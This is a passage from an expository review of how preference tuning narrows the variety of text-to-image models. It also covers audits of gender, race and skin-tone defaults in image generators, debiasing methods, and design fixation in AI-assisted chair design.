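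The reward model sees one picture at a time, so the fortieth copy of a flattering portrait earns as much as the first. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the consequence with an equation from evolutionary theory. If the possible pictures for a prompt fall into several looks, s is the share of one look, r is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward over all the pictures, then during training

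ds/dt = s (r − r̄)

During preference tuning, a look becomes more common as long as it scores above average. As it spreads, the average rises and other looks fall below it, until only the highest-scoring look remains. Suppose two looks start at 50/50 and their rewards differ by 0.1. The split reaches 90/10 at t = 22 and 99/1 at t = 46. If the rewards differed by only 0.05, this would take twice as long, but the result would be the same. With enough training, a reward model that scores three-quarter views of a chair very slightly higher than other views could eliminate all the others.

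Developers can stop this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength α, the optimal model multiplies the original odds between two looks by exp(difference in reward / α). A difference of 0.1 turns an even split into 73/27 when α = 0.1 and 88/12 when α = 0.05. The original odds still count, but a large enough difference in reward can reverse them. Preference tuning may therefore replace a default from the training data with one from the reward model.

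Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much preference tuning narrows a model's output. They built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts split equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones such as dim light or muted colour. They then tuned the model FLUX.1-dev for high HPS-v2.1 scores with three existing methods (DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO) and with their own correction, D²-Align.

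| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

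Face similarity is the average similarity between pairs of faces, measured with a face-recognition model. Style coverage estimates how much of a large collection of real artworks the generated styles cover, compared with how much a second set of real artworks covers. Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between object positions in pictures from the same prompt. Tonal variety is the sum of the spreads of saturation, brightness and contrast.

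Flow-GRPO had the highest reward but lost the most variety, with style coverage falling by three quarters and tonal variety by more than half. When twenty people chose which model best showed the requested range of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the untuned model 26.7% of the time.

DivGenBench prompts name the features they test. A typical one asks for an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows and a necklace. The benchmark is therefore little help in measuring defaults, meaning what a model produces when the prompt leaves a feature open. But it does show that models tuned with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept the same look even when the prompt asked for black and white. Users can normally avoid a default by asking for something else. Heavy preference tuning can make that less effective,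 which is arguably worse for a designer than the default itself.

### What the corrections recover, and what they cost

D²-Align is meant to correct bias in the reward model. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. Because single words give only coarse control, they learned a direction in the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt that has a similar effect. They kept the generator fixed while learning this direction, then tuned it using the corrected reward.

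The corrected model was at least as varied as untuned FLUX.1-dev on all four measures. Its reward was lower than Flow-GRPO's (0.343 against 0.367). On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.663 for the untuned model and 0.517 for Flow-GRPO. When 20 people compared pictures from all five models for 100 prompts, they preferred D²-Align 48.2% of the time.

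The correction itself may account for only part of this. Chen and colleagues tuned the generator for only 20 steps with D²-Align, against 300 with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO, which also ran for 20 steps, kept most of the original variety too. A step does not change the model by the same amount in every method, but stopping early may explain some of the benefit. The choice of reward also matters. Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 with an added reward for matching the prompt and 0.044 without it.

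*DiverseGRPO* rewards a picture partly for how much it differs from the others generated for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues group similar pictures into clusters and give each picture a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the total number of pictures and n is the size of its cluster. In a group of 24 with 20 similar portraits and 4 unusual ones that form their own cluster, the common portraits get a bonus of about 1.1 and the unusual ones about 2.4, before the bonus is weighted against quality. In one training run, the model produced a rare side view of an elephant, and the bonus helped it keep drawing that view.

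They also keep the model close to its original behaviour in the first few steps of generation and leave it unconstrained afterwards. In their measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety between pictures, which fits the evidence that layout and viewpoint settle early.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on three combinations of two generators and two reward models. They measured variety with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. The average distance was 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore (0.152 compared with 0.128), and 14% higher in each of the other two combinations. Quality scores did not fall. For the Flow-GRPO baseline, they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model because it slowed training. They also didn't include a variety score for the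 untuned models in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the original variety their method preserves.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, distinguish diversity collapse, a loss of variety, from semantic collapse, in which pictures no longer show what the prompt asked for. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for high scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, two existing methods, ReFL and DRaFT, caused both. Their own method penalizes departures from the original model and weakens the reward signal in the early steps, which they considered to have little effect on final quality. Liu and colleagues' method also leaves the early steps closer to the original model, but they protected those steps because of their large effect on variety.

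### Prompt rewriting

When a language model serves as the text encoder, it can fill gaps in a prompt before the image generator starts. Some systems also have it write a longer prompt. The developer's standing instruction to the language model is called the system prompt.

Park and colleagues compared four models that use a language model in this way (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four that don't (two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext). They used four prompts for each of 256 occupations: the occupation alone, the occupation with one personal attribute, the occupation with an attribute and an action, and a long description written by a language model. Each model generated ten images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score is 0 when all groups appear equally often and 1 at the greatest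 possible skew, and it ignores any attribute the prompt specified.

The models with a language model scored higher on average at every level of detail, but the difference looks less clear in the breakdown for six of the eight.

| Model | Language model | Occupation alone | Long description | All prompts | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | no | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
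| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | no | 0.756 | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | no | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | no | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | yes | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | yes | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The scores for each prompt type and overall use labels from the model InternVL3. Although FLUX.1 Kontext has no language model, it scored higher than SANA 1.5 with GPT-4o as the judge. These systems also differ in their training data, size and tuning, any of which could affect the score.

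A better test is to change the system prompt within one model. When Park and colleagues removed it, Qwen-Image's average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA 1.5's from 0.876 to 0.867, based on their main judge's labels. The system prompt seems to add some skew, but most of the skew remains without it. They also decoded the language models' internal representations back into words, and found that the gender and other attributes in those words matched the pictures 64% of the time. Part of that agreement could be coincidence, since most pictures of an occupation tend to show the same group.

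Longer prompts had a larger effect, including in the older models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 0.773 with the occupation alone to 0.861 with a long description, which is higher than SANA 1.5 or Qwen-Image scored on the short prompts. The language model that wrote the descriptions often added details such as "his" or "late 40s". Each detail applies to every picture made from that description. If the language model writes "his", all ten botanists are likely to be men, even if it would have written "her" another time. Writing a new description for each picture would avoid this, but the pictures would still reflect any overall preference the language model has.

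Details that users add to a prompt can also increase the skew. Adding a single attribute raised the scores, even though they were calculated without that attribute. For example, adding "female" to a prompt for civil engineers made the engineers white and blonde.

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, which has the language model identify stereotypes a prompt might invite before generation. The model then writes a new system prompt to counter them while keeping whatever the user specified. Average bias fell from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA 1.5. Generation took 5% longer for Qwen-Image and 23% longer for SANA 1.5. For occupation-only prompts, SANA 1.5's pictures matched the prompt slightly less well (0.262 against 0.275). A fixed instruction to be fair increased bias on the same occupation-only prompts, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872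 for SANA 1.5. FairPro's scores are still far from 0, which would mean an equal share for every group, though that is not always the right target.

### Recovering variety from the starting noise

At least some of the lost variety can be recovered without new training. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that models which produce near-copies can still draw a much wider range of pictures. They left the model and the prompt unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which generation starts. The procedure generates four pictures, measures how different they are, changes each starting noise slightly to increase the difference, and repeats. A second score discourages poor pictures, and a further term keeps the noise close to what ordinary sampling would produce.

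For SDXL-Turbo, four ordinary pictures had an average Vendi score of 2.0, as though only two of them were different. Optimisation raised the score to 4.0, the maximum, and increased the average DreamSim distance from 0.262 to 0.457. Predicted human preference also rose slightly. FLUX.1 schnell's Vendi score rose less, from 2.01 to 2.75, and its predicted preference fell from 0.304 to 0.293. The Vendi result is partly circular, because the procedure optimised a closely related measure on the same image features. DreamSim is a more independent check, and people's judgments of variety in a user study largely agreed with the measures.

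Even from detailed prompts averaging 67 words, FLUX.1 schnell produced very similar pictures until Harrington and colleagues optimised the noise.

Most of the change occurred in the low frequencies of the noise, which form its broad, coarse pattern. Harrington and colleagues therefore tried starting from "pink" noise, which is stronger in those frequencies, without any optimisation. This raised FLUX.1 schnell's Vendi score from 2.01 to 2.21. The result fits well with the experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, in which guidance drew pictures towards the one that appears when the coarse part of the noise is missing. With a stronger coarse pattern, more pictures presumably start further from that one.

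*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* also chooses the starting noise for a whole batch at once. It uses the model's first rough guess at the finished picture, which already shows the overall layout, main colours and positions of objects. Avoiding duplicates at that point takes less time than generating many finished pictures and discarding most of them. In one comparison, Harrington and colleagues matched the variety of the best four pictures out of 64 in about 2 seconds instead of 11.

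These results are good evidence that the model can still produce the missing pictures, but not that it is likely to. The optimised noise is close to ordinary noise in its overall statistics, so in principle chance could produce it, but a user who ran the prompt twenty more times would probably not see the same range. The optimisation also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which most commercial tools don't offer.

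### Lost variety and a skewed average

More variety does not necessarily correct a skewed average. Noise optimisation might turn four similar images of doctors into four with different poses, lighting and rooms, and still show women no more often than before. Harrington and colleagues did not measure the shares of different groups, so their results don't show whether those shares changed.

The average can also be balanced when each set of images has no variety. Suppose a language model picks a doctor's gender at random once per request and the generator then draws four pictures. Over many requests, half the doctors are women, but each user sees four women or four men. Alternating between "a woman doctor" and "a man doctor" within each set would fix that, but every picture might still have the same smile, white coat and corridor.

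Lowering guidance has a similar limitation, because it can only undo the skew that guidance added. In the idealised example, reducing w from 5 to 1 returns the split between chairs from 88/12 to 60/40 and raises the share of women among the mechanics from almost zero to 10%. That 10% comes from the training pictures and their captions, so a sampling setting that only restores the learned proportions won't change it.

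FairPro is one remedy whose effects on both bias and visual variety have been measured. In Qwen-Image, it lowered the gender bias score from 0.925 to 0.816, while a standard measure of visual difference between pictures barely changed, from 0.392 to 0.403. The age bias score fell only from 0.978 to 0.958, so nearly all the people in the pictures were still in the same age group.

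## Which people appear when the prompt does not say

To audit which people a text-to-image model draws by default, researchers write prompts that don't mention gender, age or skin tone, generate many pictures from each, and label the people in them. The share of people with each label estimates p(a | c), the probability that an unspecified feature has the value a given the prompt c. The researchers then compare these shares with a standard.

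### How an audit works

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt at its default settings, and Balestri kept all 3,200.

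The same prompt produces different people on different runs, so a small set of pictures can misrepresent how often a model draws each group. If half the people a model draws are women, the share of women in 95% of samples of n pictures will be within about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) of one half. That margin is 18 percentage points for 30 pictures, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

Balestri did not compare the results with population figures, and for "a person" it would be hard to say which population to use. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, chose prompts for which official figures exist. They named an occupation, a US place or a surname, as in "A person from Baltimore", generated 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts with three models, and compared the racial mix with US census data. Their measure was the total variation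 distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is the share of group x in the pictures and Q(x) its share in the census. It equals the smallest fraction of the pictures that would have to change group for the two to match.

The average distance from the census figures was 0.31 for both FLUX Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Yet Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones of the three, while Imagen produced the lightest and most uniform. Stable Diffusion also produced many more Asian people than the census would suggest, which Mucher and colleagues note is closer to the make-up of the world's population.

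The best-known early audits also used occupations. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that prompts about jobs and traits produced pictures that exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, according to Balestri's summary. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023) covered about 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and white people, according to Gupta and Brown.

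### Errors in the labels

Balestri labelled gender, race and age with DeepFace, a program that guesses them from a face, and did not report checking the labels against human judgement. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace on 50 of their own generated pictures, and one of them agreed with its gender label for 48. A 4% error rate could not make a model that draws mostly women seem to draw mostly men, but it matters more for rare groups. If DeepFace mistook 4% of women for men, a model that drew only women would appear to draw 4% men. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found gender bias in three automatic classifiers they ran on synthetic faces.

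The categories also cause errors. DeepFace has only two gender categories, so it labels every androgynous face as a man or a woman, and an audit that relies on it cannot detect that a model never draws androgynous people. Race is harder to label than gender. Mucher and colleagues had two people and a language model label 300 pictures. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between them and the model. A related measure fell to 0.46 for the Hispanic category, which the labellers mostly confused with White.

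Skin tone seems more objective, because software can measure it without guessing anyone's race. Most methods convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. One coordinate gives lightness from 0 to 100, and the other two place the colour between green and red and between blue and yellow. Many audits then match the colour to a scale. Dermatologists devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and it separates light tones better than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin more fully.

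In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan measure lightness and hue directly instead of using such scales. They generated images of people from 93 stigmatised groups, such as people with a disability or an addiction. Skin tones from Stable Diffusion XL were about 14% darker on average than those from two earlier versions, but about 30% less varied.

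Lighting is a problem for all these methods. Generated portraits often have a warm, cinematic glow, and experiments cited by Balestri show that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Balestri evened out the contrast in each picture and used the brightest parts of the background to estimate the colour of the light. Software then outlined the face, left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, sorted the remaining pixels into four colours and averaged the most common ones. The correction presumably works less well when the background itself is strongly coloured, such as an orange wall. It also can't remove makeup, and Balestri thinks the blush women often wore in these pictures partly explains why their skin measured darker than the men's.

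### Two models with opposite defaults

The two models in Balestri's audit had opposite gender defaults. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as men. The table also shows average skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Skin tone, GPT Image 1.5 | Skin tone, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
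|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% | – | – |

GPT Image 1.5 produced almost only men when the prompt used "a human being" and mostly women when it used "someone", although most people would treat these as synonyms. In Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the wording made little difference to gender.

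The two models' results were much closer on race. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of all the people as white, including 95.9% of those in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and labelled 38 people in GPT's as Black and 6 as Asian. Most people also looked young, with an average age of about 27 in Gemini's pictures and 32 in GPT's.

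However, the label "white" covers a fairly wide range of skin tones. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into the middle two Fitzpatrick types, compared with 6% of GPT's. The two darkest types made up at most about 6% of either model's pictures for any prompt.

Both companies presumably train on a lot of the same web material, in which men are somewhat more common than women. That could explain a lean towards men, but it is hard to see how it alone could produce 94% women in one model and 71% men in the other. The developers' choices must matter too, including which pictures they keep, how they caption them, how they tune the model and whether they rewrite prompts. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias. Preference tuning towards pictures of attractive young women would also fit the numbers, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation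 is right.

A developer can therefore change the gender default, even if neither company intended its current one. The agreement on white people is weaker evidence about the cause, because it could reflect either the shared web data or similar choices at both companies. It is also not universal. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew fewer white people than the US census would predict, though their prompts named places, jobs and surnames.

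### Audits of newer models

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested OpenAI's later GPT Image 2 alongside Imagen 4. They wrote 25 prompts based on university lectures, generated 10 pictures per prompt with each model and labelled all 500 by hand. Pictures of one person showed mostly light-skinned men, but pictures of groups were generally diverse. One possible reason is that a human rater or reward model judging one picture at a time could detect that a team is all male, but not that a series of separate portraits shows only men.

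Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, turned a wider range of recorded stereotypes into scenes that leave the relevant feature open, such as a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom. All four models they tested drew a white couple for that scene. A vision-language model rated how stereotypical the pictures were from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5, the highest of the four, and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2. GPT Image 2's pictures also matched the prompt 99.6% of the time, so following prompts well evidently doesn't weaken a default. The scores don't show how common stereotypes are in ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which another model, Qwen-Image, had leaned towards the stereotype.

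Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures for 67 occupations, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the work. *EmergencyBias* (2026) found that people with dark skin made up less than 7% of the people in either role in emergency scenes drawn by seven models. In *BAFIS* (2026), German prompts produced less gender skew than English ones for most types of occupation, but an even stronger lean towards white faces.

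Averages over many occupations can hide changes in opposite directions. Gupta and Brown found that in ten occupations historically associated with women, the share of men among the people depicted fell from 65.5% in Stable Diffusion XL to 45.2% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Over the same period, the share of men among pilots rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions to 98%.

### Family income and skin tone

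Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, compared each model's portraits with each other so that they didn't have to choose an outside standard. For each of 210 occupations, they asked for an ID-card portrait of someone from a "high income" family and one of someone from a "low income" family. They then repeated both requests, specifying a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. The three models produced 2,515 usable portraits, and the language model GPT-5 mini rated the skin tone in each on the Monk scale.

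| Model | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average shift, in Monk steps | Shift relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% | 1.54 darker | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 1.61 darker | 1.82 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 0.79 darker | 0.70 |

"Light" means the lighter half of the scale. The last column is Cohen's d, the shift divided by the typical spread of skin tones within each income group. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. The stricter wording reduced the shift by only 0.16 to 0.31 steps, and that reduction could be due to chance.

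The models draw light-skinned people by default. They draw people with darker skin more often when the prompt mentions a poor family, but even the low-income portraits mostly showed light-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues recount that Bianchi and colleagues had already linked prompts for "a poor person" to dark skin.

The labels are imperfect but probably accurate enough for differences of this size. On photographs with known Monk values, GPT-5 mini was wrong by 0.93 steps on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. Errors that affect both income groups equally would obscure the difference, not create it. A more serious concern is that GPT-5 mini was given the whole portrait. If worn clothes led it to label the same skin as darker, the labelling would account for part of the shift. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the labels on generated faces.

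### Objects and poses that come with a gender

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined which objects appear in pictures of people. They generated pictures in sets of three from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. Software then listed the objects in each picture. Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for each gender, but how often other objects appeared varied by gender. For example, men and women "playing an instrument" held different instruments.

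In all three tested versions of Stable Diffusion, pictures of "a person" also resembled pictures of a man more than pictures of a woman. On one measure of visual similarity, version 1.4 scored 0.576 for the man and 0.543 for the woman. The gap is small, but it was already present in the text encoder's output before image generation began. These models are old. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 99% of its pictures of "a person", which suggests that the result does not hold for every current model.

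What people are shown doing can also vary with gender. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures in which the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. The generator draws the requested gender correctly each time, so an audit that only counted men and women would miss this difference.

### Asking for someone else

Naming the person you want in the prompt does not always work. Dai and colleagues added either the stereotype or its opposite to each scene. In scenes where all three pictures Qwen-Image made without either addition had shown the stereotype, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time and asking for the opposite worked 54% of the time. The stereotype still appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a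 man in every picture when the prompt asked for a woman mover.

These were the hardest scenes in a collection chosen for its strong defaults, so ordinary requests should succeed more often. The collection also includes features that are hard to show in a picture, such as sexual orientation. The difference in success rate between the two kinds of request is therefore more informative than either rate alone. In both Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, this difference was close to zero in scenes without a default and grew as the default became stronger.

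Even a prompt that names a group leaves its members' appearance open. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) prompted 27 models, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, for people from 14 racial, ethnic and national groups without mentioning their looks. Human raters compared faces from 23 of the models with photographs of real people and found each model's faces more attractive. Automatic measures of attractiveness scored white faces higher on average than Black and Nigerian faces in every model.

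Such measures could favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs. On the two main measures, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in generated pictures. The measures may well be biased, but that alone doesn't explain the much larger gap in generated pictures. An illustrator who asks for a Nigerian woman can get one, but the model still depicts her less flatteringly than others.

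### Hidden instructions and the Gemini episode

Developers can add an instruction, hidden from the user, that asks for variety. This helps people who don't think to specify who should appear, but the developer has to decide when the instruction should apply. Wilson and colleagues recount that Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot in 2024 after it produced German soldiers of 1943 with dark skin. One would expect this failure from a system that varies people's appearance without regard to the scene.

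A prompt that doesn't mention skin tone can still imply it. "A lawyer" could be almost anyone, but naming an army and a date narrows the possibilities. To handle both kinds of prompt well, a system needs to know something about the setting. It also needs to let users depart from the historical record on purpose, as a novelist or theatre designer might.

Present-day scenes pose a similar problem. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by rewriting the prompt and by changing its encoded form. When they told the system which stereotype a prompt was likely to invite, the best versions raised a combined score for low bias and prompt matching by up to 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 when the system had to look up the stereotype itself. Park and colleagues found, using occupation prompts, that general instructions to be fair can backfire.

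### Changing the encoded prompt

Some methods leave the user's words alone and alter the numbers that the text encoder produces from them. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start with a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer". From these they estimate which directions in the encoded prompts separate one group from another. They then choose a projection P, which keeps some directions and discards the rest, by minimising

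−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the encoded prompts vary, so the first term rewards keeping their meaning. B holds the average encoding of each group, so the second term penalises keeping what distinguishes the groups. A larger λ removes more information about gender or race, but is also more likely to remove other information.

Removing the information does not by itself produce an even mix. It can produce people who look in between, such as a man with feminine features. Fu and colleagues therefore add some random variation back along the directions that separate the groups. They tested the method with Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations, with 12 pictures each, and scored fairness as

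1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / [2(1 − 1/k)]

where pᵢ is the share of each group and k the number of groups. Twelve pictures with six men and six women score 1, nine men and three women score 0.5, and twelve men score 0. They report a significant improvement in fairness at a moderate cost in picture quality and in how well the pictures match the prompt. As an upper limit for comparison, they used prompts that simply named a different group for each picture.

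Text Embedding Steering, the method in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjusts the encoded prompt while the picture is forming. It assigns each picture a target, such as "a female person", so that the set will match a chosen mix. During part of the process, it estimates what the finished picture will look like, uses CLIP to check whether the estimate fits the target, and changes the encoded prompt to improve the fit. It also works to keep the picture close to the original request.

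With Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method lowered a score for gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26. The test covered six occupations, with 100 pictures of each per run, and used only two genders and three racial groups. Checking unfinished pictures also takes more computation than ordinary generation.

Both methods require access to the model's encoded prompts, which users of most commercial tools don't have. Their results may also depend on the guidance setting. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that a correction made at one setting may not hold at another. The main test of each method used only one setting: 7.0 for FairImagen and 7.5 for Text Embedding Steering. Someone who turns guidance up for a closer match to the prompt would need to check again which people appear.

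### Illustrators who notice the default and those who don't

An illustrator who notices the default can specify gender, age and skin tone, and vary them between pictures. If each attempt had a 54% chance of success, four attempts would give at least one success about 96% of the time if they were independent, but attempts at the same prompt are not always independent. Repeating the request for a woman mover would probably have produced more men, and the illustrator would do better to change the wording or the model. It also helps to check whether the woman is moving boxes or just standing beside them.

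Illustrators get no warning when a model defaults to one gender or race. Four pictures of "a human being" from GPT Image 1.5 had about a 97% chance of all showing men, while four pictures of "a person" from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had about a 96% chance of all showing women. Group scenes may be falsely reassuring, since a model can draw a mixed team and still draw a man whenever the prompt asks for one programmer. Trying the same prompt in a second tool is a quick way to check for gender bias, but with these two models it would have done little to reveal that nearly everyone was white.

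## Default shapes, viewpoints and styles

Text-to-image models also have defaults for pictures without people, and furniture designers most often encounter those of shape, viewpoint and style.

### Objects and captions that leave out the obvious

Rassin and colleagues, who found that 98% of generated cookies were round, tested 12 models on 405 pairs of an object and a feature, such as a teapot and its shape. The models' average entropy, a measure of variety from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In 39% to 56% of the pairs, depending on the model, at least 80% of the pictures showed the same value for the feature, such as the same teapot shape. Half the prompts put the object in an unusual setting, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, so many of these defaults persist when the scene changes.

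The oldest versions of Stable Diffusion produced some of the most varied images, and FLUX.1-dev produced some of the least varied. Larger models tended to produce less varied images, as did models that more reliably drew the object in the prompt. It is hard to say what causes these patterns, because there were only 12 models and they also differ in training data and tuning.

Seshadri and colleagues had found that when a prompt leaves out gender, a model's pictures resemble the training pictures whose captions also leave it out. Rassin and colleagues also tested this for features of objects, such as color. They collected LAION captions that mentioned an object without stating or implying the feature ("banana", not "yellow banana") and used the same captions as prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generated pictures were almost as varied in these features as the real ones (entropy of 0.62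 versus 0.64). About 10% of the generated pictures would have needed a different value of the feature for the two sets to match, or 17% with newly written prompts.

The model itself therefore added little uniformity. Rassin and colleagues also attribute the low variety to the captions, but their comparison leaves out pictures whose captions name the feature. If bananas are just as uniformly yellow in those pictures, the variety is low because bananas are yellow, not because of the captions.

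### Ninety-six office chairs

Chen and colleagues, who applied the term "fixation" to models, looked at a single design task in more detail. They recruited ten novice designers aged 20 to 26 and gave each half an hour to design innovative office chairs. The designers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for ideas and descriptions, and Midjourney for pictures. They submitted every proposal they were satisfied with, 96 in all. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design award.

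They turned all the backgrounds white and ran the pictures through CLIP. Earlier research had linked particular parts of CLIP to shape, colour and texture, so they could measure how far apart two chairs were on each of these, as well as overall. The table shows the average distance between two chairs from the same set.

| Feature | Red Dot | Midjourney | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 16.25 | 16.05 | −1% |
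| Shape | 0.0700 | 0.0592 | −15% |
| Colour | 0.0821 | 0.0685 | −17% |
| Texture | 0.0882 | 0.0862 | −2% |

All four differences are statistically significant by Chen and colleagues' test, but the overall difference is tiny, about a twentieth of the typical spread between pairs. The test also makes the results look more certain than they are. It treats the 4,560 pairs formed from 96 pictures as separate observations, but each picture appears in 95 pairs, so one odd chair shifts 95 distances. The pictures aren't independent either, because only ten people made them and one person's chairs probably share ideas. A sounder test would resample the designers instead of the pairs.

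The gaps in shape and colour are harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues list standard deviations of about 0.0003 for these distances, but the figures are probably variances, because standard deviations that small would mean that almost every pair of chairs differed by the same amount. If they are variances, the shape gap is about 0.6 standard deviations and the colour gap about 0.9, both substantial, while the texture gap is under 0.1.

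Even so, award entries are a demanding comparison, because they come from many design teams and were reviewed by a jury that rewards innovation. The Midjourney chairs come from ten novices who had half an hour. Chen and colleagues did not include a group of designers working without AI because people can't produce photorealistic images of chairs in so little time. They also avoided retail catalogues such as IKEA's, because a house style might reduce variety. These choices are reasonable, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the sameness comes from Midjourney and how much from the novices or the time limit.

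ChatGPT may also have contributed. Nearly all the designers pasted its descriptions or prompts into Midjourney, and only two edited the prompts themselves. One designer asked for a cloud-themed chair, meaning something soft and cosy, and got sleek technology-office furniture. Another asked for a bamboo chair and got an "ergonomic structure".

To compare the written descriptions, Chen and colleagues extracted words about function and appearance and calculated a "proportion of novelty",

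P = U / (U + S)

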